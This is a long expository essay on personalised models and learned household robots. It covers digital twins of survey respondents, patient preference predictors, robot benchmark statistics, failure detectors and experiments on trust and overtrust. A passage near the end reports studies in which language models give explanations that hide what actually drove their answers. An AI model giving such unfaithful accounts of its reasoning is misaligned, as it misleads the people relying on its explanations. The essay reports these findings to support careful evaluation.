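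People react late and then overreact, so the system adjusts these corrections before applying them. Suppose the car slows to 50 km/h and the driver presses the accelerator from the 100-metre mark to the 160-metre mark, bringing it up to 60. The system assumes she was already dissatisfied before she reacted, so it extends the correction backwards by half its length, to the 70-metre mark (though never by more than three seconds of driving). It then averages its own speed and hers, so on the next trip the car does about 55 km/h there. If she accelerates to 60 again, it will do 57.5 the time after, and if she leaves the pedals alone, it will stay at 55.

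In a simulator test with 43 people, this system significantly increased drivers' satisfaction and reduced how often they intervened. The researchers recruited all of them internally, and all regularly used driver-assistance systems, so they may have been easier to please than the public. The method still has an advantage over replaying a person's own style and over ordinary demonstrations, because people respond to the car while it is driving them and don't need to know their own style or want the car to drive that way.

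However, people can be satisfied with something they would not want on reflection. In one example from Schwager and colleagues, the speed limit on a real road dropped twice. The standard cruise control slowed the car early enough to reach each new limit exactly at the sign. The driver pressed the accelerator four times and explained afterwards that he would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly. A car that did this would pass the sign above the limit. He might be more satisfied with it on every trip until he was fined for speeding.

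## Experiments comparing models of individual people with the people themselves

A replay reproduces someone's driving exactly, but only on a road she has already driven. Researchers have to test both the person and the copy in a new situation to find out whether the copy does what she would do. They have mostly used questionnaires. They give a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, a large amount of information about one person, tell it to answer as she would, and compare its answers with hers. Many researchers call such a model a digital twin.

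Digital twins copy what people say, so the results don't apply directly to a robot that handles plates. But the results show that it is hard to distinguish a copy of one person from a model of people in general. An owner has the same difficulty if her robot arrives with a general model and then adjusts to her.

### Scoring a copy against the original

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, modelled 1,052 Americans. An automated interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society, producing an average of 6,491 words per person. For each question the language model had to answer, the researchers gave it the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. As in Jain and colleagues' simulated kitchen, nobody retrained the model to personalise it.

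The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers topics such as public policy, religion and gender roles. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, and on average they repeated 81.25% of their answers. A model can hardly be expected to predict answers that people don't repeat themselves, so Park and colleagues used this figure to adjust the model's score:

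normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with herself)

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions. The model gives the same answer as she did to 68 of them, and two weeks later she repeats 80 of her own answers. The model's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. In the real experiment, the model agreed with people on an average of 68.85% of the questions, and its average normalised accuracy was 85%.

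The score doesn't show whether the model goes wrong mainly where she is undecided. She repeated 80 of her answers and changed the other 20, and the model matched 68 of her first answers. If all 68 matches were among the answers she repeated, the model got 12 of those wrong. If 20 of the matches were on questions where she later changed her mind, it matched only 48 of the repeated answers and got 32 wrong. The score is 85% in both cases.

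The score also goes up when the person is less consistent. If a man repeats only 60 of his own answers out of 100, a model that agrees with him on only 51 of the 100 questions also scores 85%. Every question counts equally, so an error about something he has barely thought about lowers the score as much as an error about his religion.

Park and colleagues also tested a model given only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology. It scored 0.71, only 0.14 less than the model based on the two-hour interview, so most of that model's score could be reached with four facts that millions of people share.

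### Copies of 2,000 people

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. The researchers held back some of the answers to test the twins. Agreement between the twins' answers and the people's was 71.72%. When people answered the same questions twice, agreement between their own answers was 81.72%, so the twins reached about 88% of that level.

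This score is slightly higher than Park and colleagues' result, but the two are not directly comparable because the scoring here gave partial credit for close answers. Random guessing earned 59.17%, or 72% when divided by people's agreement with themselves. The twins' score was a little over halfway between random guessing and people's agreement with themselves.

Some of the errors were serious. One question described a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it and a vaccine that prevented it but carried a 5% chance of death. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. At least four people in ten therefore had a twin that accepted a vaccine they had refused, which the average score does not show.

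Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a larger team that included Toubia, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular news article. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they compared their twins with several simpler methods. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the predicted answer and the person's own, as a fraction of the scale.

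| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant, but the correlation improved. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while their full twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is one point off, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. The extra questions therefore helped rank people but hardly helped predict each person's answer. Even the ranking was weak, since a correlation of 0.197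 means the twins' answers shared about 4% of their variation with the people's.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they tended to be better informed and more rational. Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation with any setup was 0.232.

### Results from 2026

Twins can reproduce how a group behaves and still reveal almost nothing about its individual members. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show this by reanalysing 12 of the experiments in Toubia and colleagues' data. In one experiment, people who read about a choice in terms of losses leaned more towards the risky option than people who read about it in terms of gains. The twins reproduced this shift at roughly the right size. But among people who had read the same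 wording, a person's willingness to take the risk was almost unrelated to their twin's. The correlation was 0.003, so randomly assigning the twins to different people would have matched them about as well. Across the 12 experiments the median correlation was 0.028, and in ten of them the correlation was below 0.10.

Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel whose members have answered surveys for years. Jia and Sharma built models of members from answers given before 2023 and tested them against later answers. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. A copy of one person would be most useful for predicting rare answers, because a model of the average person already predicts the common ones.

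The most favourable recent results come from Park and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026 and reran the study with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. For 200 participants, they checked whether each model agreed more with its person or with a generic model that had no information about anyone. The demographic model agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the person 61%, so it was mostly generic, as Peng and colleagues had found. A model with both the interview and the person's other survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The people agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

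This is good evidence that a copy can capture something individual. The copies may have done well partly because of the questions, since participants had already answered about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, and answers to about four in ten more could be inferred from what they said. Peng and colleagues asked about newer and more varied things. Three of the revised paper's authors have founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

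The improvement did not extend to choices with money at stake. Participants played five games in which they could, for example, keep a sum or share it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of the model with the most personal information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model further on the participants' answers. Its error was 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error does not by itself show that a model behaves like a particular individual.

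The owner of a dishwashing robot can use the same comparison. If the maker claims that the robot matches her 85% of the time after a half-hour lesson, she should ask how often it matched her before the lesson, and how often it matches her now on the dishes she loads differently from most people.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

The people in these studies could speak for themselves, so nobody had to act on a twin's answer. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a similar model for patients who cannot speak for themselves. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to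 continue.

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors usually ask relatives to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would help relatives by using public surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, gender and background tend to want. Earp and colleagues would instead train a language model on material from the patient herself, such as emails, health records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. The model would also estimate how certain she was and how much she would want her family involved. When Earp and colleagues made the proposal, they knew of no one who had built or tested such a system. It would also need permission to use some very private data.

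The case for such models starts with how often relatives wrongly predict what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives. Researchers asked the patients what they would want in imagined emergencies and asked the representatives to predict their answers. The representatives were right about 68% of the time. Those picked by the patients did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found doctors even less accurate. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy in the same review was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for dementia. Many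 relatives also find these decisions very distressing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that doctors often cannot simply choose the best treatment, because which one is best depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

A personalised predictor should have to beat a simple rule based on opinion polls before anyone concludes that its accuracy comes from information about the individual patient. The rule, tested by Shalowitz and colleagues, is that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise they don't. It contained no information about any individual, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while representatives were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)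 Earp and colleagues set too low a standard when they argue that relatives do little better than chance, so a predictor would only have to be somewhat more accurate than that to be useful.

A high rate of correct predictions can be misleading when nearly everyone wants the same thing. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, 200 representatives predicted whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and 96% were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. A personalised predictor would matter for the five patients who would have refused, and only one of their representatives predicted the refusal.

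### The autonomy and evidence objections

Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that a prediction from population data does not respect a patient's autonomy, even if it is right. On the strongest version of this view, a decision made for S should rest only on reasons that she accepted or would have accepted. The fact that most women of 26 would refuse the tube was never one of her reasons. Jakob Mainz adds that patients may care how others work out their wishes, not just which treatment they get.

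Earp and colleagues reply that their predictor would draw on S's words and past decisions, and so reflect her values more directly. It could also estimate whether she would have wanted a computer or her family to make the prediction. This is a good reply if the personal material determines the answer. But in Peng and colleagues' study, the full twins' answers were much closer to those of twins built from demographics alone (average distance 0.132) than to the actual people's answers (0.252). A predictor like that could produce a population estimate in S's writing style, which her family might find more convincing for that reason. Park and colleagues' newer results suggest that a long interview can make a model depend less on demographics, though most patients will have left emails, not interviews.

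A person's writing may also not contain the relevant information. Earp and colleagues cite models trained on the works of particular philosophers, which produced convincing imitations of their style and arguments. That is very different from predicting whether someone would accept a feeding tube. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* concluded that even people's life stories are a poor guide to such wishes. The vaccine question gives another reason for caution, because the twins were far more willing than people to accept a risky medical intervention.

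Earp and colleagues suggest collecting better data, including answers to direct questions about treatment and results from games in which people trade one outcome against another, which should help. But a patient willing to answer such questions could also write down her instructions, and the predictor would then be useful mainly for situations they did not cover.

### What would count as a correct prediction

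Nobody can ask S whether a prediction about her is right. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, which is why all these studies use imagined scenarios. The 68% figure therefore measures how well representatives predicted what people said about an imagined emergency.

We could call a prediction correct if it matches what the patient last said about such a case. Researchers can test that, but most patients have said little, and they might have changed their minds. Substituted judgment instead requires an answer to what *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls the counterfactual question: what would the patient decide in her present circumstances if she were able to? No one can observe that decision, and even if someone could, it might differ from what she valued, since people don't always choose what they want on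 reflection.

The counterfactual question may not have a single answer. People's choices in the experiment on gains and losses depended on the wording. If S would have refused the tube when a doctor spoke of prolonging her condition, but accepted it when he spoke of keeping her alive, there is no single choice to predict. Normalised accuracy was meant to allow for such instability, but calculating it requires asking the person twice.

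Researchers could still test a predictor better than they have tested relatives. They could record its predictions about healthy volunteers, wait until some of them face a serious treatment decision while still able to make it, and compare the predictions with their choices. They could also ask patients who recover what they would have wanted. Neither group is quite like S, but if a predictor failed with them, we would have little reason to trust it about her.

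*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but many thought the representative should decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. When nobody can check the prediction, there is good reason to leave the decision with a person. S's husband can explain why he thinks she would have refused the tube, and her parents can dispute his reasons. If a model gives only a 70% probability that she would have refused, without evidence from what she wrote or did, they have no reasons to dispute.

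## Laboratory tests of learned robots: success rates, failure warnings and explanations

Robotics laboratories can count a learned robot's successes and failures directly, because anyone can check whether a plate is in the rack, unlike what an unconscious patient would have chosen. A tester arranges some objects, gives an instruction, lets the robot work, and compares the outcome with written criteria.

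The tester sets the criteria for success, so a plate in the rack counts as a success even if the owner would have put it somewhere else.

### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar settings

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports an unusually rigorous comparison by Toyota Research Institute. The institute trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adjusted them to particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained on one task alone. The tasks ranged from turning a mug the right way up to coring and slicing an apple. The 1,800 trials on real robots included 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. Testers did not know which policy they were watching and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places for each trial.

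Success fell on most tasks when the team changed the conditions, for example by introducing new objects or more clutter. In simulation, the adjusted general models clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed ones. They also needed only a third to a fifth as many recordings of a task to match those policies. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%, so the results are more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting what a buyer would see.

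*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found a similar difference on four household tasks, one of which was cleaning a dish. A general model called π0 succeeded about 72% of the time in the familiar setting and about 14 percentage points less often with objects it had not been trained on. ACT, an older method that learns a task from its demonstrations alone, fell from 48% to 5%. A robot trained only on its owner's demonstrations would therefore probably fail more often when she bought new dishes.

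The company Physical Intelligence tested π0's successor in three real homes that had supplied none of its training data. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) report in *π0.5* that it consistently succeeded at putting dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer, with ten trials of each task in each home. Their score is roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that always left one dish in ten on the counter would score about 90% without ever finishing the job. In mock homes, a version trained on recordings from 104 other locations did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes. This is good evidence that a robot can work in a kitchen that is new to it, although the company chose the tasks and tested its own product.

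Other researchers have since tested π0.5 more severely. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen (a roboticist, not the philosopher of trust), Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. It then made 25 attempts at each of five tasks on each of four robots.

| Robot | Average success | Lowest success on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of arms (Bimanual-YAM) | 93.6% | 72%, stacking cups |
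| Research arm (Franka) | 84.0% | 68%, closing a laptop |
| Low-cost arm (SO-101) | 77.6% | 48%, cube and drawer |
| Humanoid (Unitree G1) | 0% | 0%, all five tasks |

One of the humanoid's tasks was to put a plate into a rack. Five models each tried it 25 times and none succeeded, though the best model met about a third of the criteria on average. The models had as many demonstrations as Qi and colleagues recorded for their dishwasher-loading humanoid.

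In another part of the study, testers at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, made up tasks using objects they had at hand. The models received no demonstrations of these tasks, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks testers rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. The two parts of the study used different tasks and differently trained versions of the models, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of five robot models without demonstrations and first with them. Seeing a robot perform in a shop, before its owner has trained it, may therefore reveal little about how it will perform afterwards.

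π0.5 can do badly even with 100 demonstrations per task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger, hanging mugs and packing a backpack. It succeeded in 12.8% of trials, the best result of ten models. Skilled people steering the same robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms and grippers were capable of the tasks.

The same model achieved 93.6% in one study and 12.8% in another. The robots and tasks differed, so neither figure is π0.5's overall success rate. A buyer can learn very little from a single advertised percentage unless the maker also specifies the tasks, robot and kitchen used in the test.

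Simulation makes it easier to change the setting while keeping the task the same. When Chen and colleagues varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects, π0.5's average score on 12 simulated tasks fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100. The model that had scored highest in the standard scenes fell from 22.0 to 1.6. *X2Real* (2026) reports a proportionally smaller drop for its developers' own model, from 53.9% success to 34.3%. The size of the drop varies widely between studies, but a drop is expected from the mathematics of distribution shift.

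### What 50 successes prove

Robot trials are slow, so many published success rates are based on very few of them. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), π0.5 put bread on a plate in four of five trials under familiar conditions and in all five under unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conditions surely did not make the task easier, but with only five trials, one lucky grasp changes the rate by 20 percentage points.

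Even a perfect record leaves room for a fair number of failures. Suppose a robot completes 50 tasks out of 50, and let p be its true chance of failing at each task. If the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

(1 − p)⁵⁰

For a robot that fails 1% of the time this is about 61%, so a perfect record would be no surprise. For one that fails 6% of the time it is about 4.5%. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would have produced so good a record less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the highest rate that survives is the solution of

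(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot succeeds in all n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 50 trials that is 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). A robot that did 20 tasks a day and failed at 5.8% of them would fail slightly more than once a day. The robot may well be much more reliable than that, but 50 successful trials are too few to show it. π0.5 succeeded in all 25 attempts at several tasks, but its failure rate on them could still be as high as about 11%.

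The rule also shows how much testing strong evidence requires. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and fails once a year fails once in 7,300 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more often than that, a tester would need about 21,900 tasks in a row without a failure, or three years of household use.

A maker can also get a perfect record by chance if it tests enough versions of a policy. If it tests 20 versions that each fail 6% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that at least one completes 50 trials without a failure. Publishing only that version's record would be misleading, even if every trial was genuine.

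More seriously, the rule assumes that conditions in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a robot handles everything well except stemmed glasses, and the 50 test loads contained none. It could break every wine glass at home and the calculation would still give 6%, because it applies only to the mix of dishes in the test. The Toyota team states a version of this assumption, that each trial is an independent draw from the same conditions. It randomised the order of the policies partly so that changes in the light would not favour one of them. An owner has no such protection at home, where the light changes, the cameras get greasy and someone may buy a cast-iron pan.

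### Knowing the training data and the next action

An owner needs more than success rates to decide when to step in. Transparency could mean that she knows which recordings trained the robot, that she can predict its next action, that it warns her before it fails, or that it explains its actions. A robot can provide any one of these without the others.

Knowing the training data helps a little. If none of the recordings contains a wine glass, she has good reason to keep hers away from the robot. But it would be hard to infer much more from the data. In π0.5's first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other robots, laboratories and the web rather than from mobile robots doing household tasks, and she could not predict from a list of them how the robot will hold a particular jug.

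People who know the training data completely can still be surprised. The Toyota team removed recorded moments when the robot was barely moving, because they seemed to make policies slow to start. This helped the single-task policies in simulation, but a general model trained on the cleaned data more often started a task nobody had asked for. After testing was finished, the team also found that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the training data.

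A prediction of the robot's next action is more useful to someone standing in the kitchen. Before π0.5 moves, it produces a short phrase naming its next step, such as "pick up the cutting board". A robot that displayed such phrases would give its owner a moment to intervene. The phrase does not specify the movement, though, so she could not tell from "pick up the glass" whether the robot would take it by the stem.

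*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes ways a robot can reveal more about its learning during the lesson. A robot can show its teacher two possible movements and ask which she prefers. If both movements grip the glass by the bowl but put it in different racks, she can infer that the robot has settled on the grip but is unsure about the rack. According to the review, a teacher without such feedback may be unable to predict what the robot will do until people have used and tested it extensively.

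### Failure warnings

A failure detector is a second program that runs alongside the policy. At each step it scores how abnormal the run looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how much the camera images differ from those in the recordings, how much the policy's proposed movements vary when computed several times, or how far the task is behind its usual progress.

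An engineer can set the threshold without seeing any failures. Suppose she runs 19 successful loads, records the highest score from each, and sets the threshold at the largest of the 19. If she runs a twentieth successful load under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new load sets off a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This is a simple case of a method called conformal prediction. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because the calculation uses no failed loads. Like the rule of three, it also assumes that use resembles the test.

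The failures a detector misses depend on what its score measures. One of the Toyota team's adjusted models had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, and in 89 of 200 familiar trials it never left its starting position. The scene contained nothing unusual, so a detector that looked for unfamiliar images would probably have missed the fault, though a simple timer would have caught it. When *RoboColosseum*'s testers asked a model called MolmoAct2 to close a laptop, it got the lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. The other 17 would have looked almost normal to a detector that tracked progress. Black and colleagues mention that π0.5 opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, and each of those movements would look normal by itself.

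Combining several scores would catch more of these failures but also raise more false alarms. How much false alarms matter depends on how often the robot succeeds. As a hypothetical and fairly generous example, suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks.

| | Robot that fails 16% of the time | Robot that fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 tasks | 160 | 10 |
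| Failures it catches | 144 | 9 |
| Failures it misses | 16 | 1 |
| False alarms | 42 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 77% | 15% |

The 16% is π0.5's failure rate on the Franka arm. With the better robot, more than five in six of the same detector's alarms are false. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real failures. The right balance depends on how much damage a missed failure could do, so an owner might want a sensitive detector for her crystal and a less sensitive one for plastic boxes.

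Measuring how many failures a detector misses also requires people to judge which runs failed, and they sometimes get this wrong. The Toyota team had second reviewers check about 27% of its real-robot runs, and the reviewers disagreed with the recorded verdict of success or failure in 2.3% of cases. If a detector's verdicts differ from the testers' about as rarely, some of its apparent errors may be the testers' mistakes.

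Laboratory tests often rely on people as the last safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues let their testers stop any run that threatened to damage the robot or the objects. They stopped testing one model after a single attempt at a drawer, and another after nine attempts at a microwave door. A household robot working while its owner is out has no tester to stop it, so a warning is useful only if it comes early enough for the robot to stop by itself.

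### Stated reasons

A reason is faithful if what it mentions actually influenced the action. Suppose a robot leaves a pan out of the rack, and its stated reason is that the pan is cast iron. A tester can check this by offering it an aluminium pan of the same shape. If the robot leaves that out too, the metal probably didn't influence its choice. De Haan and colleagues recommended the same kind of intervention for finding out which cue a policy uses.

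The phrases that π0.5 produces influence its movements, because the part of the model that plans movements receives the phrase and the camera images but not the owner's instruction. But the phrases contribute less to its skill than one might expect. Black and colleagues also tested a version that had learned from such phrases in training but produced none in use. It came second only to the full model, and did better than a version for which a human expert chose each phrase. The phrase also names a step without giving a reason for it. If the robot produced "Put the cutting board in the dishwasher", the owner wouldn't know whether it had mistaken a wooden board for plastic or was following her own example.

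Chatbots have begun to control robots. *RoboColosseum* tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as robot controllers. In 901 paired comparisons, they completed on average 5.3 percentage points more of a task than models built for robots. An owner could ask such a system why it put a glass where it did and get a fluent answer, so evidence about how accurately chatbots explain their own decisions is now relevant to robots too.

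In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) review findings that language models change their judgements in response to irrelevant details, such as the order of the options or the length of an answer. They warn that a model's explanation may not reveal these influences, and cite two studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified the choice with arguments that did not mention the pattern. Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked models to change a case just enough to reverse their own decision. The models tended to change far more than necessary or, when asked for the smallest possible change, too little to reverse it.

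Asking a model how sure it is does not solve the problem. Vardi and Sedoc point out that it may express high confidence and still reverse its recommendation when someone repeats the question. All of this work concerns written answers, and a robot's explanations may be unfaithful more or less often. But an owner learns little from a sensible reason for a strange action until someone changes the thing it mentions and watches what the robot does.

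### Relying on a record

If explanations are so unreliable, it may be better to judge a robot by its performance instead. Durán defends this approach, called computational reliabilism, in which a good record can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody can follow.

The robot tests support this view in one respect. Toyota's engineers had the data, the code and the model, but it took 200 trials to reveal that the robot often froze in front of a cup. They later inspected its behaviour and described the fault, but did not claim to know its cause. Similarly, people who rely on a dishwasher do not understand its pump, and they would be no more justified in using the machine if it described the pump to them.

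A test record deserves more weight if those being tested had little chance to influence it. Chen and colleagues keep companies out of their official evaluations, have three people score every trial without knowing which model they are watching, and test submitted models on hidden arrangements of objects as well as published ones. They also release the videos and allow appeals. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads evaluation across many laboratories, where testers choose their own tasks and compare two unnamed models at a time. These safeguards come close to the outside scrutiny that computational reliabilism requires.

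Such a record does not cover the policy that results from the owner's own lesson. The general model's record is still useful, since the Toyota results suggest that a good general model makes a better starting point. But π0.5's move from last place to first on the Franka arm shows that a lesson can greatly change how models rank.

She can begin a record of her own, and she can learn more from a few carefully chosen loads than from 50 similar ones. She could adapt a method that Vardi and Sedoc suggest for rating recommendations that nobody can check against a right answer. They repeat a question, reword it without changing the decision, make the situation more specific, and then extend it to related situations. The more of these changes a recommendation survives, the higher its rating. In a test on 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance, the average ratings clearly followed the experts'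 order for five of six language models.

In her kitchen, this would mean giving the robot the same load twice, then the same load with plates of another colour, then wet plates, then pans. She should include the awkward items early and stay close enough to catch them. If the robot handles a wine glass differently when the load is the same, she has found an inconsistency that she couldn't have learned about from a published success rate. However, a robot that wrongly loaded her wooden chopping board every time would still pass all four stages.

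## Experiments and surveys on whether people's trust follows reliability

An owner who tests her robot with wet plates, pans and wine glasses has a record of what it can do. That record protects her glasses only if she steps in where the robot is weak and leaves it alone where it is good. Researchers have studied whether people do this, though mostly with chatbots, simulated robots and staged emergencies.

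### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour, such as how often people accept a system's advice or press a button to stop it. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) adapted a questionnaire about trust in managers. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a robot was capable of its tasks, was concerned about their welfare and was guided by sound principles.

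The two measures can differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on advice from AI systems, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it. Someone else may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without checking whether its advice is good. The second case is a particular risk with a robot that loads dishes the way its owner does.

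In the definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt, reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Suppose a robot displays its next step before it handles each of 100 items, and its owner either lets it go ahead or takes over. Eighty of the steps are right and 20 are wrong. She lets 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones go ahead. Then

under-reliance = right steps rejected / all right steps = 4/80 = 5%

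over-reliance = wrong steps accepted / all wrong steps = 15/20 = 75%

She does a little better than chance. If she had accepted 91 steps at random, about 18 would have been wrong, and she accepted 15 wrong ones. But those 15 are still three-quarters of the 20 items that would have gone wrong if she had stayed in the living room. An experimenter who recorded only that she accepted 91% of the steps wouldn't see how few mistakes she caught. A questionnaire might not reveal it either, because she could correctly believe that the robot is right 80% of the time, so that her trust matched its average performance, and still have little idea which steps are wrong.

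People may also accept a robot's choice because they already agree with it. If an owner would have put the pan on the bottom rack anyway, letting the robot put it there does not show that she relied on it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a multi-step procedure, which lets researchers ask for a person's own answer before showing the advice. Reliance is harder to tell from agreement when a robot is trained on its owner's behaviour, because many of its choices will match hers. She is also unlikely to notice mistakes that she and the robot share. If she doesn't realise that wood splits in a dishwasher, she will let the robot put the chopping board in every time.

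Questionnaire answers can depend on things unrelated to the system. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which participants searched dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear, which kept people safe but slowed them down. The recommendations followed a script, so everyone working with the same version of the robot received equally good advice. In one experiment, people who made better choices still rated the robot as more benevolent and more principled. For every ten percentage points more correct choices, the benevolence rating was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. The competence ratings showed no clear effect of this kind, but only 78 people answered all the competence questions. An owner might similarly credit her robot for an evening that went well because she happened to be watching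 at the right moment.

Trust did respond to performance in that experiment. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and was right 80% of the time. People rated the better robot higher, and a robot's ability significantly affected how often they followed its recommendations. But they did not necessarily make better decisions with the better robot, even though following all its recommendations would have given them a perfect score.

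### Overtrust in emergencies

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, published in 2016 as *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot, secretly controlled by an experimenter, guide people to a room where they read an article and answered a survey. According to EEJournal, the robot first took half of them to the wrong room and wandered in circles. Then a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the hallway. CBS News' *In emergencies, people place too much trust in robots* reports that the robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed to a route at the back of the building, away from a doorway with exit signs.

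All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. (GTRI, Georgia Tech's research institute, reports a total of 42 volunteers.) By the rule of three, we can conclude from this result that at most about 11% of similar people would have ignored the robot in that building.

It is less clear that participants followed the robot because they trusted it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, felt it was polite to follow, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than others do. Errors during the emergency itself were the only thing the researchers found that persuaded people not to follow the robot. Even then, some followed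 it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Politeness alone would not explain why errors during the emergency made a difference when earlier ones did not.

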